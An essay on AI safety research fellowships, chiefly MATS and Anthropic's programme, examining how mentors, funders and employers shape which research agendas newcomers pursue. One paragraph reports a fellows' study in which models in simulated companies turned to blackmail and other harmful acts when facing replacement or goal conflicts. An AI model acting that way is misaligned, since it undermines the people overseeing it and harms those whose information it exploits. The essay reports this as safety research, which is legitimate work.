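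The table shows how the mix has changed, using figures that MATS staff gave in its reports and in forum discussions of them.

| Cohort | Unit | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 1/5 (mechanistic only) | About 1/3 | Not reported |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024, planned | Fellows' research | 35% | 17% | 27% |
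| Summer 2026 | Empirical streams | 8 of 34 | 11 of 34 | 13 of 34 |

The last row comes from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis that counts one stream under both interpretability and control. It suggests that interpretability's share has roughly halved, to 24%, but the comparison exaggerates the fall. The analysis counts streams instead of fellows, covers only the empirical track, and leaves out Nanda's interpretability stream. Nanda supervised ten of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. Without those ten, interpretability's share of the cohort's research would have been about a third instead of 44%.

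Even after the change, three popular areas cover 31 of the 34 empirical streams. Most of the added variety is outside the empirical streams. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists seven current tracks, including theory, biosecurity, and policy and governance. MATS introduced two of its tracks only in autumn 2026.

Fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort most wanted to meet Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at a career fair, which prompted an AI policy researcher to start a debate about the cohort. The researcher argued that MATS has a lot of influence over fellows' interests because it chooses both the fellows and the mentors, so the result wasn't simply a fact about newcomers. ERA, another fellowship, was planning for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance.

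A MATS leader replied that the program had tried to find governance mentors but that few were available. For summer 2023, MATS approached seven and only one was interested. It tried again for winter 2023–24, with little success. For the two rounds after that, it approached 25 people, which drew interest from seven more. The leader also said that interpretability was the most popular area among both applicants and prospective mentors.

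There is some evidence that mentors influence which topics fellows study, and some that applicants' own preferences do. Mechanistic interpretability rose from about a fifth of final projects in one cohort to 37% of talks in the next, where 16 of the 23 mentors were new. Applicants' interests are unlikely to have changed that quickly. But applicants also seem to have preferences that didn't come from MATS. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams, almost as many as the 627 who applied to at least one of the 13 control and oversight streams.

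The choice of mentors also affects who gets in. In the same analysis, mathematical skill strongly predicted which applicants the interpretability mentors ranked (standardised coefficient 1.16), but did so much more weakly for control and oversight (0.15). If MATS replaces some interpretability mentors with control mentors, it will probably admit somewhat different people as well as giving them different questions.

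### Who chooses the mentors?

*MATS mentor selection* describes the program's selection process as a "chain of trust". MATS selects advisors, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select their own projects. The early steps used to matter less, since MATS turned down only about two prospective mentors for summer 2023. For winter 2024–25, according to MATS, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total. MATS supported around 40 mentors and 80 fellows, so it turned away about half of the people with research questions to offer.

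One of MATS's criteria, "exploration value", could protect small research areas. It includes whether an agenda might lead to a new approach if the field turns out to need one. MATS also considers how much the agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, and what the mentor would do without MATS's support. The last criterion counts against people who can already recruit easily through a university.

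After the summer 2023 program, a MATS leader wrote that funders' preferences also partly determined which mentors MATS supported. MATS largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for other funders so that it could make more speculative bets. Cohort size also depends on how much money MATS raises, which depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for its mentors.

In a 2026 interview with Haimes, the host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that MATS had tried from the beginning to understand how its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, made its decisions. MATS then built a mentor selection committee from the experts the funder would consult, and received more money over time. Haimes saw this as a possible warning sign. Kidd replied that discussions with the funder about which research to support had been more common early on, and that MATS hadn't consulted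 it about mentors for at least two and a half years.

That answers the worry about direct pressure, but a program can follow its funder's taste without receiving any instructions. If the same experts advise both organisations, both will reject an unusual agenda that those experts dislike, and its author won't have had an independent second opinion. Kidd also said that other funders try to fill the gaps Coefficient Giving leaves and find it very hard to identify any worth funding. That may be because few good ideas go unfunded, or because those funders have much the same taste as Coefficient Giving.

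Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because MATS doesn't name its advisors without their consent. A MATS leader defended this as anonymous peer review, which lets advisors be honest about their colleagues. The leader also said the program would look into publishing the advisors' names without the ratings. A critic replied that the statistics MATS had released contained too little information for anyone else to check the chain.

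### Fellowships run by employers

Anthropic supplies the mentors for its fellowship, pays the fellows and hires many of them. It says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at the company. If that rate held for all 200, about 70 would join the staff. Some of them may later pitch projects to new fellows, which would directly pass on the research agenda they had learned as fellows.

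The hiring rate gives fellows a reason to choose a pitch from a team that might hire them. A fellow who would rather study something else could easily decide to put it off until after getting a job. The rate doesn't show that the fellowship changed anyone's interests, since people who already liked Anthropic's research were presumably more likely to apply.

Fellows who follow a company's priorities can still produce unflattering results. In one project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Fellows also work on a fairly wide range of topics, from AI security to the welfare of AI models.

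The company can also use the answers. One fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made this method a key part of the safeguards for some of its models. A newcomer with an independent idea would usually find it much harder to get a company to adopt it.

Company fellowships are more likely to miss questions that the company can't test or has little reason to raise. These might include whether outsiders should trust AI companies' own safety assessments, or when governments should stop a company from training a model. Fellows can study these questions elsewhere, such as at GovAI. The gap would become more serious if most newcomers wanted jobs at the same three companies and avoided questions those companies weren't asking.

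### Would fellows' own questions be more varied?

Letting fellows choose their own questions might not widen the range much, because newcomers tend to read the same things. Refine was designed to avoid inherited assumptions, but it relied heavily on established alignment researchers, who might pass them on. Its five fellows prepared by reading posts by five such researchers, and five established researchers had agreed to judge at least some of the results. None of the fellows developed the radically different agenda that Shimi wanted.

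The AI agents in Anthropic's automated research experiment had a similar problem when they all started from the same point. If people behave at all like those agents, 40 mentors with very different agendas could produce more variety than 80 fellows choosing their own questions after the same introductory course.

The effect of mentors' questions also depends on what fellows would otherwise have done. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done without the program, and 24% said alignment research without a mentor, 21% said work at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said classes. For about a quarter of the cohort, a mentor's question may have replaced one of their own. Many of the others might have done no safety research that winter.

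Shimi's alternative was a "generalist mentor", who would understand the problem well enough to criticise almost any approach but would have no agenda for the fellow to join. Fellows would get feedback with fewer built-in assumptions, and the program would take up less of the few established conceptual researchers' time. But Refine had only one such mentor, Shimi, so it isn't clear that a program could find enough of them for 100 fellows.

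MATS's answer is to back many agendas at once, in case some of them fail. The host of The Cognitive Revolution similarly concluded from another podcast interview with Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that well-informed experts still disagreed so much that a portfolio of research bets was the only position anyone could confidently defend.

Some invented numbers show what variety can and can't do. Suppose each agenda has a 10% chance of solving an important problem, but needs at least ten people to get anywhere. A program has 60 fellows:

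- If all 60 work on one agenda, the chance of success is 10%.
- If they split evenly across six unrelated agendas, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.
- If they split across 20 agendas, each has only three people and none succeeds.

Now suppose the six agendas all depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, each agenda has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 10% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁶), or 37%. Adding more agendas of the same kind cannot raise that chance above 50%.

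This is roughly what Shimi worried about, and counting research areas can't reveal it. A program could have equal numbers of interpretability, evaluation and control projects that all assume dangerous future systems will work much like today's language models. One forum critic of the field's priorities compared such research to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The critic wanted to give promising newcomers several years of funding to work independently on the central problems, even if that left less money for existing research.

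Newcomers should probably help today's experts if those experts have a fairly good idea of how to turn effort into progress. Otherwise, the experts' agreement about what to study is weak evidence that newcomers should study it too. The critic suspected that most experts, at least a few years earlier, would have admitted that their plans for alignment wouldn't work.

Another participant in that debate expected the most useful research to come from people who try something simple, get a strange result and investigate it. A fellow can do that with a mentor's question. In the earlier example, the fellow noticed that hints appeared in models' private reasoning but not in their answers. This raised a new question, but the fellow would need the mentor's permission to pursue it.

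Some people also defend concentrating many researchers on the same agenda. In a discussion of *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams and Jones, 2024), a MATS report on hiring, one reader suggested that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably found most of the easy results. A contributor to the report disagreed, saying that the field had a huge backlog of experiments and that each agenda could absorb more than 100 extra people if it had enough managers.

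A short fellowship may not clear much of that backlog. In winter 2023–24, far fewer mentors than expected said that MATS had helped advance their own agenda. MATS thought first-time mentors had expected more than anyone could do in ten weeks. And 95% of mentors said that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects.

### Do employers want people who originate agendas?

In early 2024, few AI safety organisations showed much interest in hiring people who use theory to come up with new research directions, though most would have made an exception for somebody with a strong record. This finding comes from yams and Jones, who drew on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and leaders of organisations. They called these people Connectors and distinguished them from Iterators, who run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and Amplifiers, who are good at managing people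 and projects. Safety teams at the largest AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators, while growing nonprofits wanted Amplifiers most.

Most small organisations already had a Connector, the founder, and needed people to work on the founder's ideas. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals on a few existing directions to many speculative new ones. Meanwhile, many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs.

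These answers are useful for getting a job in 2024, but they are a poor guide to what the field needed. One reader compared asking organisations how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Someone with a good new agenda may start an organisation instead of joining one, and the report's contributors deliberately said little about founders.

Employers' expectations have since changed. In interviews MATS held in late 2025, technical research organisations still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. MATS added that training people to set new agendas might help the field more than training more people to work on existing ones.

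The two reports aren't quite comparable. The 2024 report defined a Connector as someone who linked theory with experiments, but the later report defines Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is a much rarer skill. The later report is also a summary of impressions from 23 interviews, and its author hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

Its author told a reader that AI companies wanted something between the two types, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste". Such a person might spend years on someone else's agenda but would be very good at choosing the next question within it. Fellows could start learning this skill on a mentor's project if the mentor lets them make some of the choices.

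A fellow who starts in January 2027 and stays for a 12-month extension will be looking for work in spring 2028, after the employers' two-year forecast ends. Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. They therefore rely heavily on references from researchers they trust, and some wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation covering research taste and independence. A mentor can't say much about a fellow's choice of questions if the fellow never chose one. The evaluation might therefore give mentors a reason to allow more autonomy, which Shibayama's study suggests otherwise disadvantages supervisors in the short term.
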